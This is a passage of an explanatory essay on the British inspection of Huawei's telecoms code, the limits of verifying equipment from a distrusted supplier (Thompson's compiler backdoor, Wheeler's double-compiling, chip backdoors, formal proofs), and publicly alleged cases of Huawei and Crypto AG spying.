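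The next version, which was supposed to include all of Huawei's improvements, had only six full copies and 17 partial ones. This was real progress, but the new version still seemed to contain code with ten publicly known vulnerabilities, some dating back to 2006.

Huawei's own coding rules had little effect on the same base station. An attacker can sometimes take control of a program by sending it carefully chosen data that overflows the space set aside for it and overwrites other parts of memory. Programmers can prevent this by using safe copying functions, which check the length first, and Huawei had banned the unsafe ones. On a circuit board that handled messages from outside, the centre counted over 5,000 uses of safe functions for copying memory and over 600 uses of unsafe ones. About 22% of the uses of text-copying functions were unsafe.

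In some places, programmers had given an unsafe function the name of a safe one. Anyone checking the code would have seen the safe name and probably moved on. The board suspected that some developers were "actively working to hide bad coding practice" instead of correcting it.

Huawei also supplied different versions of the same product to different customers. In 2019 the centre had to examine five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators, each with its own code. Huawei told the centre that they all came from a single worldwide product line, but the Oversight Board had seen no evidence of this. British inspectors therefore could not rely on other countries' tests, and a very small team had to repeat much of its work.

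### Old circuit boards and a faulty repair

Many of Huawei's products in Britain ran on another company's old operating system, which would lose normal support in 2020. Huawei had planned to keep some of these products in service beyond that date. The system was also weak by modern standards because all its programs shared one area of memory, so a flaw in any of them could expose the rest. Huawei had not noticed the problem before the NCSC pointed it out, and work on the networks began only 18 months later.

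The remedy was to update or replace a very large number of circuit boards across the country, which engineers often had to visit. Huawei and the operators had dealt with 17% of the boards by the end of 2019. They dealt with another 35% in 2020, which the Oversight Board called remarkable progress during a pandemic. A further 23% reached the end of their supported life that year, which took them out of the plan but did not repair them. The other 25% still needed work at the start of 2021.

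In 2019 the centre also found critical vulnerabilities in fixed broadband equipment, in code that handled messages from the customers' side of the network. The code was some of the worst the inspectors had seen, and the old operating system lacked modern defences that might have limited the damage. British operators had to take what the board called "extraordinary action" to protect themselves. The board did not publish the details.

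Huawei repaired the vulnerabilities within the agreed time, but in doing so its engineers added a command that turned off the product's extra layers of protection. The board considered this a major new fault and thought it showed "a complete lack of security awareness". The NCSC told Huawei to rewrite the code completely and redesign the product's security. Huawei changed a large amount of code but did not finish the rewrite in 2019. By the end of 2020 it had rewritten some of the relevant code and corrected all the vulnerabilities, and the centre had re-examined the new code.

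This episode shows the system's strengths and limits. The inspectors found a dangerous flaw before anyone is known to have exploited it in Britain, warned the operators and caught the mistake in the fix. But only Huawei could fix the flaw, and each fix was new code that someone had to inspect.

### Carelessness or sabotage?

In both 2019 and 2020, the NCSC said it did not believe the defects were "a result of Chinese state interference". Darroch had similarly judged in 2013 that genuine design or coding errors could explain the vulnerabilities found up to then.

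The evidence supports this. The faults were spread throughout Huawei's products, and many were basic or already public, so any capable attacker could use them. A state that wanted secret access would probably prefer a few flaws that only it knew about. Many of the bad habits also made Huawei's own work harder, for example by leaving it unable to reproduce its own software.

However, the judgment covers only the defects that the centre found. It probably missed many more, given that fewer than 40 people found several hundred in a single year, and some of the missed defects could have been deliberate. Some of the known faults are also what a saboteur might want, such as the command that switched off a product's defences and the unsafe functions under safe names. The NCSC had good reasons to blame poor working practices for the command, including other evidence of carelessness around it. But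 a deliberate fault is easier to pass off as an accident when a product has many accidental ones.

The inspection therefore measured Huawei's competence but provided little evidence about its loyalty. A careless company is about equally likely to produce bad code whether it is loyal to its customers or would betray them, so by Bayes' rule, finding bad code should hardly change a buyer's view of the company's loyalty. Excellent code should hardly have changed it either, since a hostile supplier could also employ good programmers.

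Incompetence affects the risk in other ways. State hackers could exploit Huawei's mistakes without the company's help. Poor record-keeping also made Huawei's assurances less reliable, even if its managers were sincere. The NCSC wanted to trace every binary back to the code and the programmer behind it. Without that, Huawei could not rule out that an employee had slipped something into a product for Chinese intelligence.

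The centre may also have deterred Huawei from hiding a backdoor in the code it sent for inspection, though not from adding one later in an update. This deterrent was weaker while Huawei sent only part of the code and nobody could confirm that the equipment ran the code it had sent, and it grew stronger as both problems eased.

### From full assurance to limited assurance

In 2016 the Oversight Board was satisfied that the centre had done its part in assuring the government that any risks from Huawei were "sufficiently mitigated". *Huawei cyber security evaluation centre* (2017), the board's third annual report, used the same words. In 2018 the board said the 2017 report had already explained that missing source code and the failure to reproduce binaries limited the assurance anyone could give. The 2017 report's main conclusion did not yet reflect those limits.

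In July 2018, the board announced that it could provide "only limited assurance" that the risks had been sufficiently mitigated. It gave two reasons: the lack of binary equivalence and the outdated software from other companies. It kept this verdict in 2019 and 2020. The table gives the main results for each year. Each report covers work done in the previous calendar year.

| Report | Product evaluations completed | Binary equivalence | The board's conclusion |
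|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | One product | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | No further products | Limited assurance, with no material progress |
| 2020 | 42 | Eight builds | Limited assurance, with limited progress |
| 2021 | 24 | Eight builds | Progress on individual faults, but no overall improvement in quality |

The board did not make clear whether the eight builds it reported in 2021 were new. Evaluations fell that year because of the pandemic, since staff could do most of their work only inside the secure building.

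The board's "limited assurance" concerned whether Britain could go on managing the risks from Huawei's equipment in the long term, given how the company developed and supported its products. The board said it was not commenting on the current security of British networks, which was a matter for the operators, the regulator and the government. It thought the inspectors' discoveries helped, because operators could plan around known faults. The NCSC argued that even limited assurance was possible only because the centre had made the defects "fairly well understood".

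The verdict changed mainly because the inspectors had learned more, and there is little sign that Huawei's engineering had deteriorated. The early verdicts therefore look too generous. In 2016 the board expressed confidence in the centre's assurance while the centre was still receiving incomplete code and could not match any of it to the equipment in use. The board did mention then that Huawei's code fell short of good industry practice and that work on binary equivalence was at an early stage, but readers who looked only at its conclusion would have been more reassured than the evidence justified.

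The reports also cannot show whether Huawei's products were worse than those of its rivals. The centre examined only Huawei's equipment, and every manufacturer's products have flaws. A similar team with full access to Nokia's or Ericsson's code might or might not have found fewer problems. The NCSC compared Huawei with the standard it expected of a good manufacturer.

### Huawei's promise to change

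Huawei was slow to accept the criticism. In 2016 the centre described many of the faults in the company's build process, but Huawei rejected the findings. The NCSC later concluded that the centre had been right and that the problems ran throughout the company.

By September 2018 the board had lost patience and asked for a plan to repair just one product, the 4G base station. Huawei delivered a document in October that admitted some of the problems but mostly described how its processes were supposed to work. The NCSC and the operators rejected it. Huawei had another four weeks to improve the plan but made no real progress.

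Huawei then accepted the criticism and promised to spend $2 billion over five years to transform how it developed software across the company. The board welcomed the money but called it "a proposed initial budget for as yet unspecified activities". Huawei had made similar promises in a 2012 document on cyber security, and the board had seen no discernible improvement as a result. The NCSC's technical director thought five years was about the best anyone could hope for.

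A year later, the Oversight Board still had not seen a credible plan or a reasonable account of how Huawei would allocate the money. The 5G products were only slightly better than the 4G ones, and the centre had found serious vulnerabilities in a product that had already been through the programme. Huawei usually fixed specific faults when the NCSC insisted, but the NCSC saw no evidence that the company was changing the practices that caused them, though Huawei was then only in the second year of the five-year programme.

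The 2021 report was more favourable. During 2020 Huawei had fixed all the vulnerabilities the centre reported, and had kept to its plans for the outdated circuit boards and for binary equivalence. The board dropped the phrase "limited assurance" from its conclusions, but still found no overall improvement towards the quality the NCSC expected. The NCSC looked forward to giving better assurance, mainly because it expected new legislation to raise standards for all suppliers and give the government more control over Huawei's equipment.

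### The centre after 2020

American sanctions had made it harder for the centre to obtain testing equipment, and in November 2020 Huawei and the NCSC agreed to move the centre into a separate company, Cyber Security Evaluations Limited. Huawei still owned this company indirectly, and Ernst & Young continued to audit the centre's independence. The board expected the centre to do less work on new products, because in July the NCSC had advised operators to stop buying some of them.

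Huawei confirmed that the centre would carry on in the same way through 2021, and the NCSC described it as essential to managing the Huawei equipment that remained in British networks. The board does not appear to have published another annual report since June 2021, so the public record of the inspectors' findings seems to end with their work in 2020. It is unclear how much the centre still does.

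## Can equipment from a distrusted builder be verified at all?

Even a much larger team than the one in Banbury might have been unable to promise that Huawei's equipment contained no backdoor. Olav Lysne, a computer scientist at the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway, took up this problem after several countries barred Chinese suppliers. *The Huawei and Snowden Questions* (Lysne, 2018) reviews each branch of computing that might help a buyer check a product without trusting its maker. Lysne reported that experts were about evenly divided on whether this was possible, but he concluded that it was "not feasible given the current state of the art".

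Most security tools assume that the maker and the owner are on the same side. Antivirus software, for example, looks for malicious code that has already been analysed, or for changes from a clean copy. If the maker put the malicious code there, nobody has analysed it and there is no clean copy. Lysne is also pessimistic because of a mathematical limit, the size of modern systems, and the tools and chips used to build them. Some of these obstacles are more serious than others.

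### What no program can decide

Nobody can write a program that would tell a buyer, correctly in every case, whether another program will ever do harm. The proof goes back to Alan Turing, who showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever (the halting problem).

Suppose somebody had a procedure P that always answered correctly. A programmer could then write a program Q with these instructions:

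1. Run P on Q itself.
2. If P's answer is that Q will stop, run for ever.
3. If P's answer is that Q will run for ever, stop.

Whatever P answers about Q is wrong, so P cannot exist.

The same limit applies to detecting harm. Take any program U and build a new program that first runs U where it can do no damage, then deletes the owner's files if U ever finishes. The new program does harm only if U finishes, so a perfect detector of harmful programs would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Lysne adds that no procedure can reliably identify harmful passages of code either, even if it doesn't have to decide whether they will ever run. According to *Intractable Problems in Malware Analysis and Practical Solutions*, Fred Cohen proved that no program can detect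 all computer viruses precisely, and Chess and White later described a single virus that no program can detect precisely.

These results rule out only a procedure that gives the correct answer, yes or no, for every program. A checker that may also answer "cannot tell" is possible, and so is a proof about one particular program. It is easy to prove that a program that prints a greeting and then stops will halt, and people have proved far more about larger programs written with proof in mind. A buyer can also refuse any program that the checker cannot clear. Honest suppliers would then have to write simpler code and would sometimes have good products rejected, but a hostile supplier could no longer rely on the theorem to get malicious code accepted. Lysne accepted that a buyer might tolerate many false alarms if the checker seldom missed malicious code. *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*,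 by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, also discusses what analysts can do in practice.

Real computers have limited memory, so a machine could in principle answer many of these questions, but this helps very little. A device with only 300 bits of memory has more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe, and Lysne thought exact methods would need at least a thousand years for programs of realistic size.

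### Size and secret triggers

The amount of code is a more practical obstacle. An operating system can have tens of millions of lines, and more software runs above and below it. Lysne cites an estimate that a full analysis of Windows would take 35 to 350 person-years, even with the source code. The Banbury centre's 39 people would have needed one to nine years for Windows alone, and Microsoft would have changed much of it before they finished.

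Testers can run the equipment without understanding its code, but a hidden function may wait for a signal they never send. If the signal is a 64-bit number, trying every possibility at a billion per second would take nearly 600 years.

Equipment can also behave differently when it is being tested. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with electronics that recognised an emissions test and cut pollution while it lasted. In ordinary use the engines emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as American rules allowed. Investigators caught the company by studying the exhaust, without analysing the code. Monitoring equipment in service can therefore reveal what inspection misses, but it is little use against a shutdown, because the first sign is the damage itself. It may also miss spying, since a device can leak small amounts of information undetectably.

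### A backdoor that is in no source code

In 1984 Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, published *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, a lecture on how a backdoor could survive even a perfect reading of the source code. The backdoor relies on the compiler, which is itself a program that an earlier compiler usually translated.

Thompson described a compiler that recognised the Unix login program and added a backdoor while translating it. The login program's source code stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would have seen the code that added the backdoor. He therefore made the compiler recognise its own source code too, and add both alterations to every new compiler it produced. He could then delete them from the source code. Anyone who used the tampered binary to translate this clean source code would get another tampered compiler.

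Lysne pointed out that this would let a dishonest supplier hand its source code to a suspicious customer without risk. The supplier's ordinary programmers would not need to know about the backdoor, so fewer people could reveal it. He applauded Huawei's offer to show customers its source code but thought it fell far short of revealing what the equipment could do. Thompson drew a broader moral, quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson* (2015): "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself."

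Attackers used a simpler version of the idea in 2015. They added malicious code to Xcode, Apple's tool for building iPhone apps, and put the altered copy on a Chinese file-sharing service. Developers who downloaded it unknowingly built infected apps and distributed them through Apple's App Store.

Thompson's attack also exposes a gap in the British test of binary equivalence. The centre rebuilt Huawei's software with Huawei's own tools, so a tampered compiler would have put the same backdoor into both copies, and they would have matched. There is no public evidence that Huawei's compilers had been tampered with.

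### A second compiler as a check

For many years Thompson's attack seemed to have no good answer. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a doctoral dissertation, supplied one. In the simplest case, a buyer has the source code and the binary of a compiler, A, and the supplier says that A translated its own source code to make this binary. The buyer also needs a second compiler, T, from somewhere else, and proceeds as follows:

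1. Translate A's source code with T. The result, X, is a new version of A. Its binary looks different from A's because T translates in its own way, but X should do the same job because it comes from the same source code.
2. Translate A's source code again, this time with X, and call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with A's original binary, bit by bit.

X and A should do the same job, so they should produce the same output from the same source code. If Y and A are identical, A's binary corresponds to its source code, and a reader of that code can find anything in the binary. If A contained Thompson's backdoor, X would lack it, and Y would differ from A. Wheeler demonstrated the method on several compilers, including the widely used GCC.

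A match is proof only if, in Wheeler's words, "certain other assumptions hold". The most important assumption is that T does not contain the same hidden change. T can have other faults, as long as they do not affect how it translates A. The compilers must also always produce the same output from the same input, or the binaries may differ even without a hidden change.

It can be hard to be sure that T is independent. Some compilers descend from ones written in the 1970s, and compilers from two different firms may share an ancestor. A buyer can repeat the test with several other compilers, and an attacker would then have had to tamper with all of them to go undetected.

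In a mailing-list thread with the same title as the dissertation, Evron (2009) pointed out that the same doubt arises about every other part of a computer, until people have to take something on faith. Wheeler replied that the "compiler" in his method can include other components. This broadens the check, but the buyer still needs a trustworthy machine on which to compare the results.

In his chapter on how suppliers develop software, Lysne wrote that verifying a supplier's tools was "most likely futile", because they were built with other tools, which were built with still others. This was too pessimistic for compilers. Wheeler's method, which the chapter does not discuss, lets a buyer who has the compiler's source code and a suitable second compiler detect Thompson's attack, though somebody still has to read the source code.

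### Changes hidden in chips

Thompson warned that tampering becomes harder to detect at lower levels of a machine, and the chips are the lowest level. Lysne describes an experiment in which researchers gave a processor a backdoor by adding only 1,341 logic gates, the small circuits that carry out a chip's basic operations. A modern chip can have hundreds of millions of gates, and in one with 100 million, the addition would be about one gate in 75,000. A specially marked network message activated the backdoor and gave the sender control of the whole computer. Inspectors could have read every line of the computer's software without finding the backdoor, because it was in the chip.

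Engineers describe a new chip in something like a programming language, and software tools turn the description into a layout of gates. A tampered tool could add gates that the designers never see, and so could the factory. Specialists can strip a chip layer by layer and map its circuits, but this destroys the chip, and the result applies to other chips only if they are identical. Lysne also found no mature method for working out what so many gates do together. His negative conclusion is strongest for chips, because neither Wheeler's method nor a proof about software can show what a factory put on them.

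### Flaws that look like mistakes

LeFebvre (1985), in *Trojan horses*, quotes Thompson's remark that a compiler's mistranslation of certain code is a "bug" if accidental and a "Trojan horse" if deliberate. The compiler's code could be the same in both cases.

A hostile supplier could leave in an error that its honest engineers might easily have made. If inspectors found the error, the supplier could apologise and correct it. It would lose one way into the network but very little of its reputation, so deniability makes betrayal less risky. But other countries' hackers could find and use the same error. A backdoor that opens only to a secret password keeps rivals out, but is much harder to explain as an accident.

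In 2016 the American security company Kryptowire found that software on several models of Android phone was sending users' text messages, contacts and call histories to a server in China without their consent. Shanghai Adups Technology, which had written the software, said it had done so for a Chinese manufacturer. One of its lawyers called the software's presence on phones sold in the United States a mistake. Somebody had clearly written the function on purpose, but outsiders could not easily check the excuse that it had reached American phones by accident.

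Sometimes the buyer doesn't need to know the builder's intent. If engineers can show that a product contains no flaws of a certain kind, they have ruled out both deliberate and accidental ones.

### Independent builds and parallel suppliers

Some partial remedies do not require anyone to understand the whole system. One is the reproducible build, which lets anyone with a program's source code and the right tools produce exactly the same binary. Several organisations can build the program separately and compare the results, so they would notice if an attacker had tampered with one organisation's computers. This resembles the British centre's binary equivalence, except that many parties can check. If they all use the same tampered compiler, however, they will all produce the same tampered binary, so they also need Wheeler's check. As at Banbury, matching binaries do not show that the source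 code is safe.

Lysne had more hope for containment, which means designing a system so that no single supplier can do great harm. Engineers have long built computers that keep working when parts fail. If the danger is that one part will stop, one spare is enough. If a part might give false results, several parts have to do the same job and vote. To outvote N parts that give false results, the system needs N + 1 that give correct ones, or 2N + 1 in total, so three parts are enough to handle one bad part.

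Suppose that three suppliers each have an independent 10% chance of being hostile. The chance that at least two of them are hostile, and can win a vote, is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

Voting therefore cuts the risk of false results by almost three-quarters compared with relying on one supplier. But if all three handle the same confidential data, a single spy is enough, and the chance that at least one of them is hostile is

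1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27%

Using more suppliers can make a system harder to sabotage but easier to spy on. Buyers can reduce the risk of spying by giving each supplier only part of the data. They can also encrypt the data so that equipment that only carries it cannot read it. However, encryption does not prevent a shutdown, and the buyer has to trust whoever made the encryption equipment.

The 10% risks may not be independent either, since rival products can contain the same chips or the same free software. British operators also had only three large suppliers of radio equipment to choose from, and putting equipment from all three on every mast would be very expensive. Dividing the country among them is cheaper, but each area still depends on one supplier. Ordinary faults tend to affect a few machines at a time, whereas a supplier that turns hostile makes all its equipment suspect at once, so the spare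 capacity has to cover all of it.

Lysne nevertheless considered containment the most promising approach, and perhaps the only one that could work against a shutdown function hidden in a chip. Containment can limit the damage even if nobody has found the function beforehand.

### Proving that software lacks certain flaws

Formal verification is the use of mathematical proof to show that a program meets a written specification. The computer scientist Tony Hoare introduced a notation for such proofs in 1969. A simple example is

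{x + 1 < y} x := x + 1 {x < y}

The braces on the left contain a condition that holds before the program runs, and the braces on the right contain what must be true after the instruction in the middle adds 1 to x. If y is the size of a block of memory and x is the position where the program will write, a proof of this kind can show that the program never writes past the end of the block. Such overflows were among the dangers that worried the inspectors in Banbury. The proof covers every value of x and y that meets the first condition, not just the particular values tried in a test.

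Lysne thought formal verification was the only method that might one day guarantee the absence of unwanted functions. He was particularly interested in proof-carrying code, an idea from 1996 in which the supplier provides the proof and the buyer only checks it. Checking is easy, but producing the proof took an enormous amount of work. The developers of seL4, the small central part of an operating system, needed 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) gives the example of CompCert, a verified compiler whose proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. The Common Criteria, an international standard for secure products, already required formal verification at its highest level, but this cost too much for most projects.

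In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI language models were well suited to writing proofs because their errors would do no harm. If a model writes an invalid proof, a small program called a proof checker rejects it and the model has to try again. A buyer who trusts the checker need not trust whoever wrote the proof, so even a distrusted builder could supply one.

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that formal software verification had become practical on a large scale. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. While doing so, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify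 123 Open Source*, 2026), about 900 times the length of seL4's. The comparison shows how much easier proofs have become to produce, but the seL4 developers proved the much stronger result that their program does everything its specification requires.

The libraries in Claude's proofs came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that feeds open-source programs huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether they fail. Each test uses an entry point, a small program that passes the input to the library. The proofs cover 239 entry points, or about two per library, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains. They show that each program will finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Ordinary testing could try only a tiny fraction of those inputs. The proofs don't cover other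 ways of using the libraries.

The proofs apply to the compiled code. In 2018 Lysne objected that most formal methods dealt with source code, which left room for a dishonest compiler. If a compiler had added a memory error to one of these programs, the proof would have failed, so nobody has to trust the compiler about this kind of flaw. Lysne also concluded that formal methods could not keep up with the growth of software. That no longer seems true of simple properties like these, although Huawei's base stations ran much larger programs than a single library.

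### What a proof leaves out

A program could satisfy everything that Claude proved and still contain a backdoor. Thompson's altered login program would let in an intruder who entered the secret password, without crashing or causing a memory error. A hidden command could likewise make a router stop forwarding traffic without either fault.

To exclude such behaviour, the specification would have to state who may log in, which commands the equipment may execute and where it may send data. Lysne noted that a complete specification takes enormous work even for a moderately complex system. A hostile supplier who wrote the specification could leave out the requirement that its backdoor violates, then provide a valid proof of the rest. The buyer therefore has to write the specification or study it closely, though the checker can verify the proof.

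A proof about software also assumes that the hardware works as described. Claude's proofs use a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V processor, which has an openly published instruction set. If a chip contained 1,341 extra gates, it would not match the model, and the guarantee would not apply.

A proof covers one exact version of a program, and every update replaces that version. Updates were one of Lysne's main reasons for thinking that a supplier's past conduct could not justify trust, because a company that was honest when it sold the equipment could later turn dishonest and alter everything it had sold. When a proof took years, buyers could not have demanded a new one with every update. If AI makes proofs quick and cheap enough, a buyer could refuse any update that came without one. This would make it harder for a supplier that turned hostile to introduce the flaws that the specification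 excludes, but the buyer might have to wait for a proof before installing an urgent security fix.

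## Was Huawei's equipment ever turned against its customers?

Inspection could not rule out a hidden function, so much of the public argument was about whether anyone had caught Huawei misusing its position. Nobody has published proof that the company, or the Chinese state acting through it, turned its equipment against a customer. The most serious allegation is that Chinese spies among Huawei's technicians tapped an Australian network in 2012. In other cases, customers found that Huawei's staff had access they should not have had, but did not find that the staff had used it to spy.

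Showing that Huawei could have listened to calls is much easier than showing that it did, but it also proves far less, because anyone who maintains a network can do things to it that the owner would not want. Even proof of spying would not show whether Huawei's managers ordered it, an employee did it for the state, or outside hackers exploited a flaw.

### The Australian update

Bloomberg reported in December 2021 that Australian intelligence officials had told their American counterparts in 2012 about a sophisticated intrusion into Australia's telecoms systems. According to the report, the intrusion began with a software update for Huawei equipment at a large operator. The update looked legitimate but contained code that recorded everything passing through the equipment and sent it to China. The code deleted itself after a few days.

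The Australians had traced suspicious traffic to the equipment, but too late to find more than fragments of the code. They reconstructed the attack using informants and intercepted conversations, and concluded that Chinese intelligence had infiltrated the ranks of the Huawei technicians who helped maintain the network.

Nearly two dozen former officials who had been briefed on the case confirmed it to Bloomberg, and seven of them described the evidence in detail. Six said that American agencies had found a similar attack in the United States that year, but would not elaborate. Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary at the US Department of Defense, confirmed on the record both the Australian intrusion and the tampered update. Mike Rogers, a former chair of the US House intelligence committee, would not discuss the incident, but said that governments had privately seen evidence of tampered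 updates and that the problem was "all about administrative access".

Two of Bloomberg's sources had heard that the operator was Optus, which said it knew of no such incident. TPG, which had taken over the other large Australian operator using Huawei equipment, said there had been no such malware in its network. Huawei answered in its *Media Statement on the Bloomberg Report* that its software packages would reject a tampered update and that its service engineers could not compile source code. It also asked why Bloomberg had quoted politicians and former officials but no independent technical experts.

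That is a fair complaint. The number of witnesses also means less than it seems to, because they were mostly repeating briefings that went back to the same Australian investigation. Their agreement is good evidence of what the Australians believed, but it adds little evidence that they were right. Flournoy learned of the case only after leaving the government. Still, the account is detailed and consistent, and officials of two governments took it seriously for years, so the intrusion is fairly credible. The role of Huawei's technicians is less certain because it rests on secret sources that no outsider has examined. Bloomberg found no evidence that Huawei's senior managers knew.

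If the account is correct, reading the source code of Huawei's products would not have revealed the attack, because the malicious code came in an update and soon vanished.

### What Huawei's staff could reach in the Netherlands

The Dutch operator KPN began using Huawei's technology in 2009 and considered having Huawei manage all the Chinese equipment in its mobile network. KPN asked the consultancy Capgemini to assess the risks. The newspaper de Volkskrant obtained Capgemini's confidential 2010 report and published its findings in April 2021.

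Six Chinese technicians from Huawei were managing equipment in the core of KPN's network from its headquarters. According to Computer Weekly's *Reports raise alarm over Huawei access to Dutch networks*, Capgemini found that Huawei's staff could listen to any KPN number, both from KPN's buildings and from China, and could see which numbers the Dutch authorities were tapping. It described this access as "unauthorised, uncontrolled and unlimited" and a breach of Huawei's agreements with KPN. The investigators could not tell whether the technicians had tapped any calls, because nobody had kept a record of such listening and the software was entirely in Chinese.

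KPN replied that Capgemini had analysed risks and had not established that Huawei monitored anyone. City A.M.'s *Huawei and Dutch telecoms firm hit back over spying report* quotes KPN as saying it had "never observed that Huawei took client information". Huawei denied that its workers had unauthorised access. KPN decided against handing over full maintenance of its core network, partly because of the report. But it later awarded Huawei several contracts for parts of its 3G and 4G core, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei could have eavesdropped on Dutch mobile network's calls, report says*.

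The Capgemini report is the best public evidence of what Huawei was able to do, because a customer commissioned it privately and had no reason to exaggerate. KPN observed no theft, but that is weak evidence that none occurred, because there were no access records that would have shown it.

A similar gap appeared at Telfort, a KPN subsidiary. In 2011 KPN's auditors found that a new system holding the details of millions of customers did not properly record who entered it or what they did. Huawei had access because it helped build and run the system as a subcontractor of the American company HP, which was responsible for most of the faults. When a member of parliament asked whether Huawei had taken data, the government answered that it did not know and that KPN had found no sign of it (Buitenweg and Keijzer, 2021, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*). The government refused to comment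 on a report that Dutch intelligence had found a hidden route to customer data in 2019.

The de Volkskrant journalist Huib Modderkolk returned to that discovery in a 2024 book. Two employees of the Dutch intelligence service AIVD told him that the service had found data in the hands of a Chinese hacking group, and that Huawei had access to exactly the same data. VPNGids' *Huawei accessed personal data via server room at KPN* (2024) reports that one of them called it the most demonstrable case of Huawei espionage at the time. KPN said its investigation had found no unauthorised route and no stolen data, and Huawei denied the claim.

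Unlike the Capgemini report, this account alleges actual use. But it relies on two anonymous sources, and the hackers could have taken the data from KPN without Huawei's help. Matching data would be strong evidence only if few others could have had access to it, and Modderkolk's sources did not publicly establish that.

After the 2021 story, the Dutch telecoms regulator examined the system that KPN uses for legal wiretaps. The Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken en Klimaat* (2022), a letter to the lower house of parliament, reports that KPN ran the system itself and controlled who could enter it. But some administrators lacked the required certificate of good conduct and had no personal accounts, so KPN could not properly trace what each had done. The regulator fined KPN €450,000. The investigation covered the system as it stood at the time, so it could not establish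 what Huawei's technicians had done in 2009.

### The African Union's nightly transfers

China paid for the African Union's $200m headquarters in Addis Ababa, which opened in 2012, and Huawei supplied most of its computer systems. In January 2018 the French newspaper Le Monde reported that the building's servers had sent large amounts of data to Shanghai between midnight and 2am every night for five years. An African Union computer scientist had noticed the traffic in January 2017. The African Union then bought new servers and declined a Chinese offer to configure them. Security experts also found microphones in desks and walls.

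Le Monde relied on several unnamed people inside the African Union, and the Financial Times soon reported that it had confirmed the story. China's ambassador called the story "absurd", according to Hong Kong Free Press (2018). The chairperson of the African Union's commission also denied any Chinese hacking.

New America's *What's the Deal with Huawei and This African Union Headquarters Hack?* (2019) examined whether the case implicated Huawei. Le Monde had written of backdoors, but neither it nor anyone else explained how the data had left the building. Charles Clancy, a former US National Security Agency researcher, told Congress that the Chinese army could have installed its own tools without Huawei's knowledge. Huawei said the facilities it supplied had no storage or data transfer functions. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier claim, on its own website, that its system put all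 the African Union's computing and storage resources in the central data centre.

There is reasonably good evidence of the theft, but not of Huawei's part in it. China had built the whole headquarters, so its spies had many ways to get in. According to a Reuters journalist who spoke to VOA, Japanese specialists warned the African Union in January 2020 that some of its servers were sending security camera footage to a website linked to a Chinese hacking group. It is unclear whether the two incidents are connected.

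### Vodafone's routers and the police interfaces

Bloomberg reported in April 2019 that Vodafone had found backdoors in Huawei equipment in Italy. The story, which TechCentral republished, drew on Vodafone documents from 2009 and 2011. The main problem was that Huawei's home internet routers ran Telnet, an old protocol for controlling devices remotely. Vodafone did not allow Telnet and asked Huawei to remove it. Huawei said it had done so, but testers found they could still start it. Huawei then refused to remove it fully, because it needed Telnet to configure and test the routers during manufacture.

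Vodafone's head of information security, Bryan Littlefair, was particularly worried that Huawei had gone from "agreeing to remove the code" to "trying to hide it". People involved in the discussions told Bloomberg that the flaws lasted beyond 2012 and also affected Vodafone in Britain, Germany, Spain and Portugal. Vodafone disputed this, saying that Huawei had fixed the faults at the time, that there was no evidence of unauthorised access, and that the Telnet service "would not have been accessible from the internet", according to Reuters' *Vodafone found security flaws in Huawei equipment in 2011, 2012*.

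This is one of the better-documented cases because both companies accept that the flaws existed, but it is a case of poor security and evasive behaviour by a supplier. Many manufacturers used Telnet for maintenance. Stefano Zanero, a computer security professor in Milan, thought the flaws had all the characteristics of a backdoor, including deniability and a tendency to return in later versions of the code. Those characteristics would also fit a careless supplier that kept reusing old code.

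The American government made a broader claim in February 2020. Most countries require operators to let the police tap particular customers, and suppliers build interfaces into their equipment for this purpose. US officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei had been able to use these interfaces secretly for more than a decade. Axios' *Huawei equipment has secret "back doors," U.S. officials claim* (2020) quotes Robert O'Brien, the national security adviser, as saying the United States had evidence that Huawei "has the capability secretly to access sensitive and personal information". The Register's *Uncle Sam* (2020) reports that the officials declined to say whether they had seen Huawei use this access.

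Huawei answered that international standards required every supplier to provide the interfaces, and that only operators' vetted staff could use them, on the operators' premises. One of its officials told the Journal that access without permission was "extremely implausible and would be discovered immediately". Lin (2020), in *Senior Huawei Official Acknowledges Ability to Clandestinely Access Mobile Networks*, took this as an admission that such access was possible. This reads a lot into a remark by an unnamed official, and Huawei explicitly denied to The Register that it had the capability. Lin's doubt that operators would notice is better founded, since noticing would take constant vigilance and KPN had not even kept records.

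### Proved cases with other suppliers

Crypto AG, the Swiss maker of cipher machines, shows that a state can turn a trusted supplier against its customers for decades. The CIA and West German intelligence bought the company in 1970. *The intelligence coup of the century* (Miller, 2020) reports that the two agencies and the NSA controlled the company's hiring, weakened its encryption and chose which countries it sold to. During parts of the 1980s, its machines accounted for about 40% of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The Germans left in the early 1990s, but the CIA continued until 2018.

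Crypto AG stayed in business despite repeated suspicion. Documents released in the 1970s showed that its founder had corresponded with a senior NSA figure, and the Soviet Union and China never bought its machines. In 1992 Iran arrested one of its salesmen, who did not know he was selling rigged equipment. Swiss federal police then investigated, but had to stop without establishing who owned the company. *Fall Crypto AG* (Geschäftsprüfungsdelegation, 2020), a report by the Swiss parliament's intelligence oversight committee, found that the Swiss foreign intelligence service had known since 1993 and did not tell its minister. The public got proof only when journalists obtained the CIA's internal history.

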